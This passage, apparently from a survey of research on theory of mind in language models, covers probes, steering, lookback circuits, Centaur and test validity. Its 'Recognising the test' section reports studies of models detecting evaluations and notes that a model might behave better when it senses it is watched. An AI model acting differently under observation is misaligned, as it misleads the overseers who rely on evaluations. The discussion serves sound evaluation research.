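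The last pattern had a large effect and random patterns of the same kind did not, so the models' answers depend on something along that direction. But the pattern represents a false statement that the character believes, which describes the right answer to every false-belief question and to no true-belief question. We would therefore expect it to raise the false-belief score and lower the true-belief score even if it did not improve the model's tracking of who saw what. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, since the share of stories it got right in both versions did not change. Mistral's share nearly doubled, so for that model the pattern did more than bias answers toward false beliefs.

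The pattern also carried over from questions about belief to questions about what the character would do next, where applying it raised Mistral's false-belief score from 30% to 40%.

### Size, fine-tuning and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran similar probes on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models from 2023. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the probes identified the narrator's view with 95% accuracy. Accuracy for the character's view rose with model size, to around 80% for Llama-2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models and very little in the largest.

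When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels, probes scored at chance. This doesn't rule out that the real labels correlated with a superficial cue in the stories, because a probe can't predict shuffled labels on new items in either case. Their other check is more reassuring. Probes given only a small number of summary dimensions kept most of their accuracy, so the result did not depend on giving the probe thousands of weights to fit.

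They also varied the prompt. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or an irrelevant statement from another story, lowered accuracy for the character's view. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story also tended to lower it, though the researchers had expected this to help. Stating the character's initial belief raised it. The narrator's view could be read with about 95% accuracy or better in every case. Stray spaces and small changes of wording also altered GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's stories. The results from inside the network suggest that such sensitivity can begin before a model chooses an answer.

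Bortoletto and colleagues then built a steering pattern from the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers. It raised the scores of Llama-2 13B's chat version from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. Because both scores rose, a simple bias towards the original contents can't explain the improvement. However, the pattern might make the model better at picking right answers of any kind. Testing it on factual questions about the same stories would show whether its effect is specific to belief.

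### From "Bob" to "beer"

Probes and steering show where information is and that some of it affects the model's answers, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in between in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. In the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds, and the prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw it filled.

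The researchers propose that the model works with marks for order ("first character", "second object") as well as with the words themselves. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the steps are these:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activity at "Bob" and "bottle" carries the marks for first character and first object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activity at "beer" holds copies of those two marks, alongside a mark for first drink. This binds the character, object and drink together.
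3. By layer 34, the marks for the character and object in the question have reached the last token of the prompt. They match the copies stored at "beer", and this match brings forward the mark for first drink.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that mark to fetch the word "beer" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It relies on ordinary attention, in which the weight that the last token gives to an earlier token s is

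weight on s ∝ exp(q · k_s / √d).

Here q is a list of d numbers computed from the last token, and k_s is a list computed from token s. Matching marks make q · k_s large. For example, if the exponent is 6 for "beer" and 1 for "coffee", "beer" gets e^5 (about 148) times as much weight as "coffee".

To test the account, the researchers ran the model on two stories. In the original story, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the tea story into the same place in the coffee story and let the model finish.

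| What the copied activity carries | Answer in the original story |
|---|---|
| Nothing that settles the answer yet | Coffee |
| The mark for first drink | Beer |
| The word itself | Tea |

Copying activity from layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. Copying it from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The swap should not have produced "beer" if the model had simply carried the answer word forward or recalled a stock reply to this kind of question.

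In a further test, the researchers swapped the marks at the characters and containers. This changed both the copies stored with the drinks and the copies in the question, so the copies still matched and, as expected, the model's answer stayed the same. When the researchers also held the activity at the drinks fixed, only the question's copies changed, and the model gave the other drink.

### When one character can see the other

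Bob doesn't know what is in Carla's cup unless the story states that he can observe her actions. Prakash and colleagues gave the network stories stating that he couldn't, and copied in its activity from matching stories stating that he could. They checked whether the network's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

Copying the activity at the visibility sentence worked only in layers 10 to 23, and copying it at the question and the tokens after it worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, only copying both at once worked. The researchers explain this as another lookback. The visibility sentence gets its own mark, later tokens get a copy of it, and a match between the two brings forward information about the observed character. Changing one copy without the other breaks the match. The researchers are less certain what information is brought forward, but think it is probably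 the observed character's mark.

The larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B gave the same pattern of results. The evidence beyond these simple stories is more limited. On BigToM, the collection that includes Noor and the milk, Llama-3-70B went through similar stages at similar layers, but the marks occupied different parts of its activity. A tool that finds the mark in one kind of story would therefore miss it in the other. With three characters, Qwen2.5-14B used the same mechanism when nobody could see anybody else. When the stories specified who could see whom, none of the three models solved them consistently, so there was no reliable performance to explain.

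The main stories also leave out the hardest part of a false-belief task, because no character ever holds a false belief. Bob either knows what the cup contains or has no idea. The text specifies who can observe whom, and the prompt includes the rule for turning that into an answer. Characters in BigToM do hold false beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues describe their evidence from it as preliminary.

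### Belief, fiction and yesterday

When a character has a false belief, the model also has to keep two values for the same object and give the right one. Steele and colleagues studied this with the blue and red cup in several open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They searched for the smallest part of a model's activity that would change the answer when copied in from another run.

They found two such parts. The one at the colour holds the value, and copying it changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief, at 87–95% of full strength. The one at the end of the question selects which value to give. The researchers copied this second part from a text about someone's belief that a different object was green into the incomplete sentence "The cup is", which the model would normally finish with "red". The answer became "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup was, and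 never "green". So the copied activity carried something like "answer according to the belief", but not the colour from the original text.

Removing this second part from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B cut the model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is much better evidence than a probe could give that the model uses the second part.

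In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers asked whether the selecting mechanism is special to belief. They trained a small part of the activity to control answers about one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to others, including beliefs, films, paintings and the past. Their measure was

transfer = (effect on other contexts − effect of a random part) / (effect on its own context − effect of a random part).

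Transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. This machinery handled belief much like the other cases. For example, it handled "Anna believes the cup is blue" much like "in the painting, the cup is blue".

A general mechanism like this is better described as one part of theory of mind, because tracking which context a value belongs to is evidently not enough to work out what somebody believes. Qwen2.5-3B has the mechanism and can keep a stated belief apart from reality. But when it had to infer a character's belief from which of two people the character had seen painting a cup, its accuracy depended heavily on the order in which the two painted. Models with seven billion parameters could do this regardless of order.

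The lookbacks come closer, because they connect a belief to what the character did or saw. But a model could use the same binding step to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which has nothing to do with minds. In all of these experiments, the correct answer is a drink or a colour, not what a character wants or will do.

A general mechanism can still be part of theory of mind. People also need ordinary memory to follow Sally and Anne, and the definition of theory of mind doesn't require a part of the brain or network that does nothing else. The parts do have to work together, which one could test with a story in which Anna wants a red cup, by swapping only the activity that carries her belief about the cup's colour. If the model uses beliefs as theory of mind requires, the swap should change its prediction of whether she will pick up the cup, and should change it in the opposite direction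 if she wants a blue one. Doering and colleagues made similar edits to their observer network, but they had built that network with a separate variable for beliefs.

These experiments on belief used models from 2023 or 2024, none of which was a reasoning model. A model that writes out "Anna didn't see this" before answering could keep track of beliefs partly in its own text, and would then need less of these internal mechanisms.

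### The order in which the parts appear

If following who did what is part of theory of mind, a network should probably learn it first. Rivière, Jones and Trott tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (June 2026), using copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. They measured the probabilities of the models' answers, not their internal activity, so the study is still behavioural, although it tracks how the ability develops.

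One study used the 192 moved-object items that Trott and colleagues gave to 41 models, and added questions about plain facts, such as where the object was at the end. Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed around chance on the belief questions at every size. OLMo 2 models were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens, and the 7B and 13B versions improved on belief late in training, while the 1B version did not. Before the 13B model improved on belief, it learned where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it, and it generally did better on those questions than on the belief questions.

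We would expect this order if belief tracking builds on situation tracking, but also if the factual questions are easier, because the story states where the object is, while the reader has to infer what an absent character thinks. Part of the late improvement may also be a change of bias. At about the time the 13B model got better at false-belief items ending in "goes to get", it suddenly got worse at true-belief items ending in "thinks". A growing preference for the original location would produce both changes.

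The model also could not reliably identify who had first put the object down, even though it tracked that character's beliefs best. When asked where the character who moved the object thinks it is, the model favoured the old location, especially if the other character had missed the move. In the lookback account, a model can answer because it links each character to what that character did. OLMo 2 13B may lack a working version of this mechanism. On Prakash and colleagues' stories, its instruction-tuned version was right only 52% of the time when no character could see another, compared with 95% for Llama-3-70B.

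A stronger test of dependence would interfere with the earlier ability. If researchers removed the activity that records who moved the object, a model that uses that record to track beliefs should lose track of the beliefs too.

### Asking a model about a state someone else put there

Other research tests whether models can introspect, or notice their own mental processes. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025 and published as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity associated with a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The models could sometimes detect the insertion and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but even they usually missed it.

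When people report their thoughts, nobody else can check the report directly. Here, Lindsey chose which concept to insert, so the model's report can be checked against it. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, and the model couldn't get it from a familiar plot in its training data.

Other shortcuts remain. A model might say yes whenever someone asks about injected thoughts, so the test needs trials without an insertion, which play the same role as true-belief controls. Inserting the pattern for "bread" also makes a model more likely to write about bread, whether or not it has noticed the insertion. If it has already written the word, it could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. A report of an insertion is more convincing when the model makes it before mentioning the concept.

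Success would not show that a model understands other people, since it could detect a change in its own activity without tracking what Sally has seen. But the design could help study theory of mind. In the swapping experiments, the researchers chose what the altered activity should mean and used that to predict the model's answer. They could also ask the model to explain its answer. If someone swaps the activity that carries Anna's belief and the model predicts a different action, its explanation should refer to the new belief. An explanation that still cites the belief stated in the story gives a reason that did not produce the prediction.

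## When behaviour justifies attributing an ability

People who accept the same results still disagree about whether language models have theory of mind, partly because they mean different things by the question. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman distinguish between asking whether a model gives the same answers as people and asking whether it reaches those answers by the same computation.

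A person who sees actions A infers mental states M from them through some computation f, so f(A) = M. A model uses its own computation f′ to produce answers M′. It matches human behaviour if M′ = M on the test items, and it matches human computation if f′ = f. Many different computations give the same answers on a limited set of items, so matching human behaviour doesn't establish that a model matches human computation.

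Hu, Sosa and Ullman illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching its own forehead suggests that it recognises its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera picks up a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

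Hu, Sosa and Ullman think the distinction between matching people's behaviour and matching the computation behind it explains much of the disagreement. The favourable studies mostly show that models give the same answers as people, while the unfavourable ones use altered stories as evidence that models reach their answers differently, so both can be right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman would rather study the computation, because nobody could test all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

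Requiring f′ = f is a strict standard, though. Psychologists do not agree on what f is. People may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or judge directly from visible cues. A model might also use a method no human uses to track what each character has seen. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf consider it a bias to dismiss such a method just because it is not ours.

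The case for attributing theory of mind to a network is stronger if its answers depend on what the character saw and wanted, across situations that differ in other ways. A lookup table of old answers can't do this for new items. Behaviour can provide evidence if the new items are different enough, which is why Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend benchmarks like AGENT. ToMnet-G and the Bayesian planner both did well on AGENT's ordinary trials, and only the trials left out of training revealed how differently they worked.

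### A model trained to match people

Centaur is a useful case because its developers trained it directly to match human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into plain text. This dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far in that participant's experiment.

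The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists designed for specific kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
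| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. The other rows test whether it can handle experiments that were not in its training. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 had included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's largest lead is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model did hardly better than guessing evenly among the three options, which would score ln 3, or 1.10.

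In all these tests, Centaur was given the participant's real choices up to that point. Binz and colleagues consider it a harder test to have Centaur generate a whole session, with its own choices as the history. In a gambling task that measures exploration, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as is also true of people. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on both predicting and generating behaviour, and concluded that it was not yet ready to stand in for human participants.

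Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that this infers human-like mechanisms from human-like performance, which they call the ascription fallacy. Centaur was trained to agree with people, so we should expect good agreement whatever mechanism produces it.

They also tried other language models that had no special training on the two-step task but could look up information about its structure. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This is good evidence that a close fit doesn't require whatever Centaur learned from Psych-101. It is weaker evidence that we can't infer anything about mechanism from a close fit, because the other systems were also language models and may have worked in much the same way as Centaur.

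### Taking the task away

Some critics removed information that a human participant would need. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur predicted choices better than specialised models even when given no task at all. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

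Such patterns can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose people choosing between two options repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50,

which is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56 on Psych-101. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is only rough, but it shows how far one habit can go without any knowledge of rewards or instructions.

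In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people's behaviour best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised model |
|---|---|
| Instructions and a record of the session | 4 of 4 |
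| The record without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record with an order to always answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

Centaur did significantly better with the full input than in any other condition, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. They still conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

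The last condition supports their conclusion best, since a list of key presses contains nothing about trees or gardens. The record without instructions still describes each tree and the points the participant won or missed, so a good reader could work out most of the task. The order to always answer "J" is also a doubtful test of a model meant to predict people, because the participants never saw that order. The record shows them pressing other keys, so after a few trials the best prediction is that this person is not following it.

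Changing the task for people as well would be more informative. Researchers could reverse which trees earn points, or tell volunteers to always press J, and check whether Centaur's predictions change in the same way as the volunteers' choices. A predictor that relied only on people's habit of repeating choices would miss the change.

Ding told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the aim was to distinguish performing well from performing well for the right reasons, not to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, thought that four tasks shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the wider programme. The Nature paper's authors had not replied to Live Science when the article was published.

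### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that predicts behaviour perfectly might not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could fit any sufficiently regular data. When The New York Times (2025) raised a similar objection with Marcel Binz, he agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box".

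He and his colleagues had already tried one way to develop a theory from a predictive model. They reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each. From the data, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the recommendations and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers made this a formal model, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model got wrong. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised model that combined the two strategies fitted the data as well as Centaur did and is easy to interpret.

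*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) took the idea further. Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each experiment, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with the results, and the researchers tested the resulting theories on ten held-out human experiments. According to the paper's full title, theories from simulated data can generalise to people. This use of Centaur doesn't depend on whether it thinks like a person, because a theory that predicts new human data well is supported by those data even if it came from a source very unlike a person.

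### Human errors and human limits

*Centaur: A model without a theory* also objects that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports two examples from Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven, and it could be made to "respond" in one millisecond.

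Whether this counts against a model depends on the claim being made about it. Recalling 256 digits is a serious failure if Centaur is supposed to be a model of human memory, but a good result if the question is only whether it can remember digits. The reaction time matters less in either case, because Centaur doesn't press any keys and only writes a number where a participant's reaction time would go.

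The same issue arises in theory of mind. People who know something tend to overestimate how much others know about it, a bias called the curse of knowledge. Someone who has watched Anne move the chocolate may slightly overestimate the chance that Sally will look in the box. In a paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' collection *ToM4AI 2026*, Nutchanon Yongsatianchot found no such bias in GPT-5 and asked whether the model had perfect theory of mind or lacked a human bias.

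People tend to judge other people's beliefs to be closer to their own than they are. Attributing beliefs doesn't require this bias, so a model without it may have the ability to a higher degree than people do. The missing bias is also evidence about how the model works. One explanation of the human error is that people start from their own view of the situation and adjust it for what the other person has missed, but usually not quite far enough. A model that never makes the error may start from its own view and adjust fully, or it may not start there at all.

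Alon and colleagues note in their introduction that cognitive scientists treat bias as evidence of how the mind is structured, while engineers treat it as a fault to correct. They suggest that human biases may help with social life, for example by building trust and saving effort. They also consider the opposite view, that AI systems need not copy human social intelligence and might do less harm if they didn't.

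However, a model that deals with people does need to account for their biases. Suppose Bob has seen Anne move the chocolate, and the model is asked where Bob expects Sally to look. The model should allow for Bob's curse of knowledge, even if it doesn't have the same bias. Testing this would be more useful than testing whether the model makes the same mistake as Bob.

When a model makes the same error as people, that is also weak evidence that it uses the same process, because it can learn an error such as the "thinks" bias from text alone. The evidence is even weaker for Centaur, because its training rewarded it for reproducing people's errors.

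### Unfair failures

Critics who dispute what a failed test shows often appeal to the distinction between competence and performance. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machine vision. Tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make an image classifier give it an absurd label. Many researchers took this as proof that machines see differently from people, but human eyes cannot register changes that small, so people never face the same test. Firestone argued that a comparison should place similar constraints on people and machines, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

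Earlier studies of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another gave people instructions and practice but gave language models neither. They concluded that the models handled these sentences worse than people. When Andrew Lampinen gave a model a short prompt with some examples, it did better than the human participants.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied such demands more systematically in 2024. They tested language models on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar judgements, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each. For grammar, the more demanding method asks the model which of two sentences is better, and the less demanding one compares the probabilities the model assigns to each. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the gap was larger for smaller models and those with less training.

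This can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose a small model and a large one both track beliefs correctly 90% of the time. The small one copes with the format of the question half of the time and the large one 95% of the time. If both things have to go right, the scores are

- small model: 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%
- large model: 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

and the whole difference comes from the format. Which format is easier also depends on the model. Comparing probabilities spares a small model from having to produce an answer, but it prevents a reasoning model from working the answer out.

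Millière and Rathkopf consider it another human-centred bias to overlook these demands, because people tend not to notice demands they meet without effort. Hu, Sosa and Ullman similarly argue that as models improve, researchers need more complicated versions of altered false-belief stories to make the models fail, and that the complications test other things, such as knowledge of physics or the ability to follow a long text.

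Wording can mislead as well. In one item from Shapira and colleagues' study, an engineer finds a hard drive with the wrong label, and her boss tells her to ignore it. The story introduces the label with "Yet, confusingly", which primes the reader to expect somebody to be confused. Some altered stories mention that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the transparent bag. People wouldn't normally mention this, so a reader may take it as a hint that Sam can rely only on the label.

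### Testing an excuse

But every failure can be explained away like this, by saying that the story was too long, the wording was odd, or the question was unclear. Someone who counts every success as evidence of the ability and excuses every failure will end up attributing it to anything, including a program that always names the original location.

An excuse is testable if it names a particular demand, because the experimenter can then measure that demand separately. Suppose someone claims that a model fails the transparent-container story only because it doesn't infer that John can see the cat. The experimenter can ask the model whether John can see it. If the model answers yes in 90% of stories but predicts John's belief correctly in none of them, trouble with transparency can explain at most about a tenth of its failures. If it answers yes in only 10% of stories, the excuse is credible.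 The experimenter should ask the two questions in separate chats, because the first answer could otherwise serve as a hint.

The excuse can also be tested on other items. If a model fails because it has trouble with transparent containers, it should also fail questions about them that don't involve beliefs, such as whether a guard can check the contents of a glass box without opening it. It should do well on belief questions when the story doesn't depend on transparency.

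Finally, removing the demand should help a subject that has the ability more than one that doesn't. Changing an open-ended question to a choice between two containers will raise almost anyone's score, because guessing is now right half the time. Telling the model to remember that John was out of the room may just give it the answer. A good check is to try the easier test on a simple program that uses a known shortcut. If the change lets that program pass too, it has removed the need for the ability along with the unwanted demand. Matched true-belief items can also be used to check for this.

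Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that researchers state the extra demands of every test, control for them, and collect human scores on the same items. For a product that could harm its users, they accept that a strict test with every complication left in may be the right one. A customer who has been misunderstood is unlikely to care whether the system lacked the ability or had it and failed to use it.

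### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists cannot check a score against the ability directly, so they check whether it relates to other measurements as expected. For example, scores on a good test of theory of mind should correlate more strongly with scores on other theory of mind tests than with scores on vocabulary tests.

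Abilities that occur together in people may not in models. A written driving test is a reasonable guide to who can drive partly because most people who take it have also had lessons in a car. Someone who had only memorised the booklet could pass and still be unable to park. A person who can tell that Mary doesn't know about the mouldy chips can nearly always predict that she will buy them, but the models in Gu and colleagues' study often could not. A short test that works for people because one skill usually comes with the others may therefore be weak evidence of a model's abilities.

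One might instead calculate correlations between test scores across many models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why this is difficult. Larger models do better on almost everything, so two tests can correlate strongly just because size helps with both. Suppose scores on a false-belief test and a mental arithmetic test each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and are otherwise unrelated. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and an analyst who didn't account for size might conclude that the tests measure a single ability.

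The standard correction is

r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)],

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. In this example it gives zero. If the two tests had correlated at 0.75, it would give 0.11 / 0.36 ≈ 0.31, a modest connection beyond the effect of size.

But simply removing the effect of size would throw away something real, because larger models may do better on false-belief tests precisely because they are better at tracking beliefs. Kearns therefore places ability between size and scores. In simplified form,

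ability = effect of model size + other differences between models

score = effect of ability + measurement error.

Social scientists had used statistical models that included abilities and measurement error but not the size of the language model, and the main "ability" they found was largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists had included the effects of size but not measurement error, so their estimates also reflected quirks of the particular benchmarks. Kearns combined the two approaches in one statistical model and fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The combined model fitted better than the social scientists' kind and had no dominant factor standing in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than the computer scientists' kind did.

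Nobody seems to have applied this method to theory-of-mind tests yet. *CogToM* would be a natural place to start, since Tong and colleagues gave 22 models the same 46 kinds of task. The analysis would test whether models that do unusually well for their size on false-belief tasks also do unusually well on others, such as those involving perception or hints. Twenty-two models is a small sample for this, and several come from the same families, so they are less independent than 22 people would be. The analysis would also need tasks of similar difficulty that don't involve minds, because a common factor might otherwise reflect only how well each model reads.

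Statistics of this kind also assume that the model stays the same during testing. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn about "training away", in which a company updates a model on the items it failed. The model's score may then rise while its name and way of answering stay the same, much as a lookup table for multiplication improves whenever someone corrects its latest wrong answer. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend open models, whose weights researchers can keep fixed.

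### Recognising the test

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92.

Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score. In one of de Haan and colleagues' altered stories, Claude recognised a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer, which was wrong for the altered story. Another model might recognise the same task, treat it as a possible trick question and read more carefully than it would in ordinary use. In tests of deception, a model might also behave better in response to signs that it is being watched, and its score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour when those signs are absent.

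Theory-of-mind stories have a more general version of this problem. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide the use of theory of mind into two steps. Someone first has to notice that another person's beliefs matter and decide how deeply to think about them, then work out what those beliefs are. A reader given a question such as "Where will Sally look for the chocolate?" doesn't have to do the first step.

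To show this, they took questions from Hi-ToM and FANToM and asked models how many levels of belief each one involved. GPT-4o was nearly perfect and GPT-4o-mini did well, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo did poorly. Counting the names in the question often gives the right answer, so the result is not evidence of much social skill in GPT-4o. It does support their point that these questions make the need for theory of mind obvious.

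In ordinary life, no one tells an agent when it needs to consider other people's beliefs. An assistant drafting an email to a colleague, for example, has to notice for itself that the colleague missed yesterday's meeting. Moore and colleagues' persuasion game tested a similar ability, because the persuader had to realise for itself that it should ask about the target's beliefs. An agent can also err by looking for hidden motives in a friendly partner and seeing threats that aren't there.

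Researchers could measure how much a model's success depends on recognising a familiar test by presenting the same belief problem in two forms. One would be a textbook story, and the other a long email thread in which the model must write the next message to a colleague who missed a meeting. A model that does well only on the story may need the familiar form, or it may have lost track of the facts in the longer text. Researchers should therefore also ask it who attended the meeting and what happened there. Some threads should instead involve a colleague who attended and needs no explanation, because otherwise a model could pass by explaining everything to everyone.
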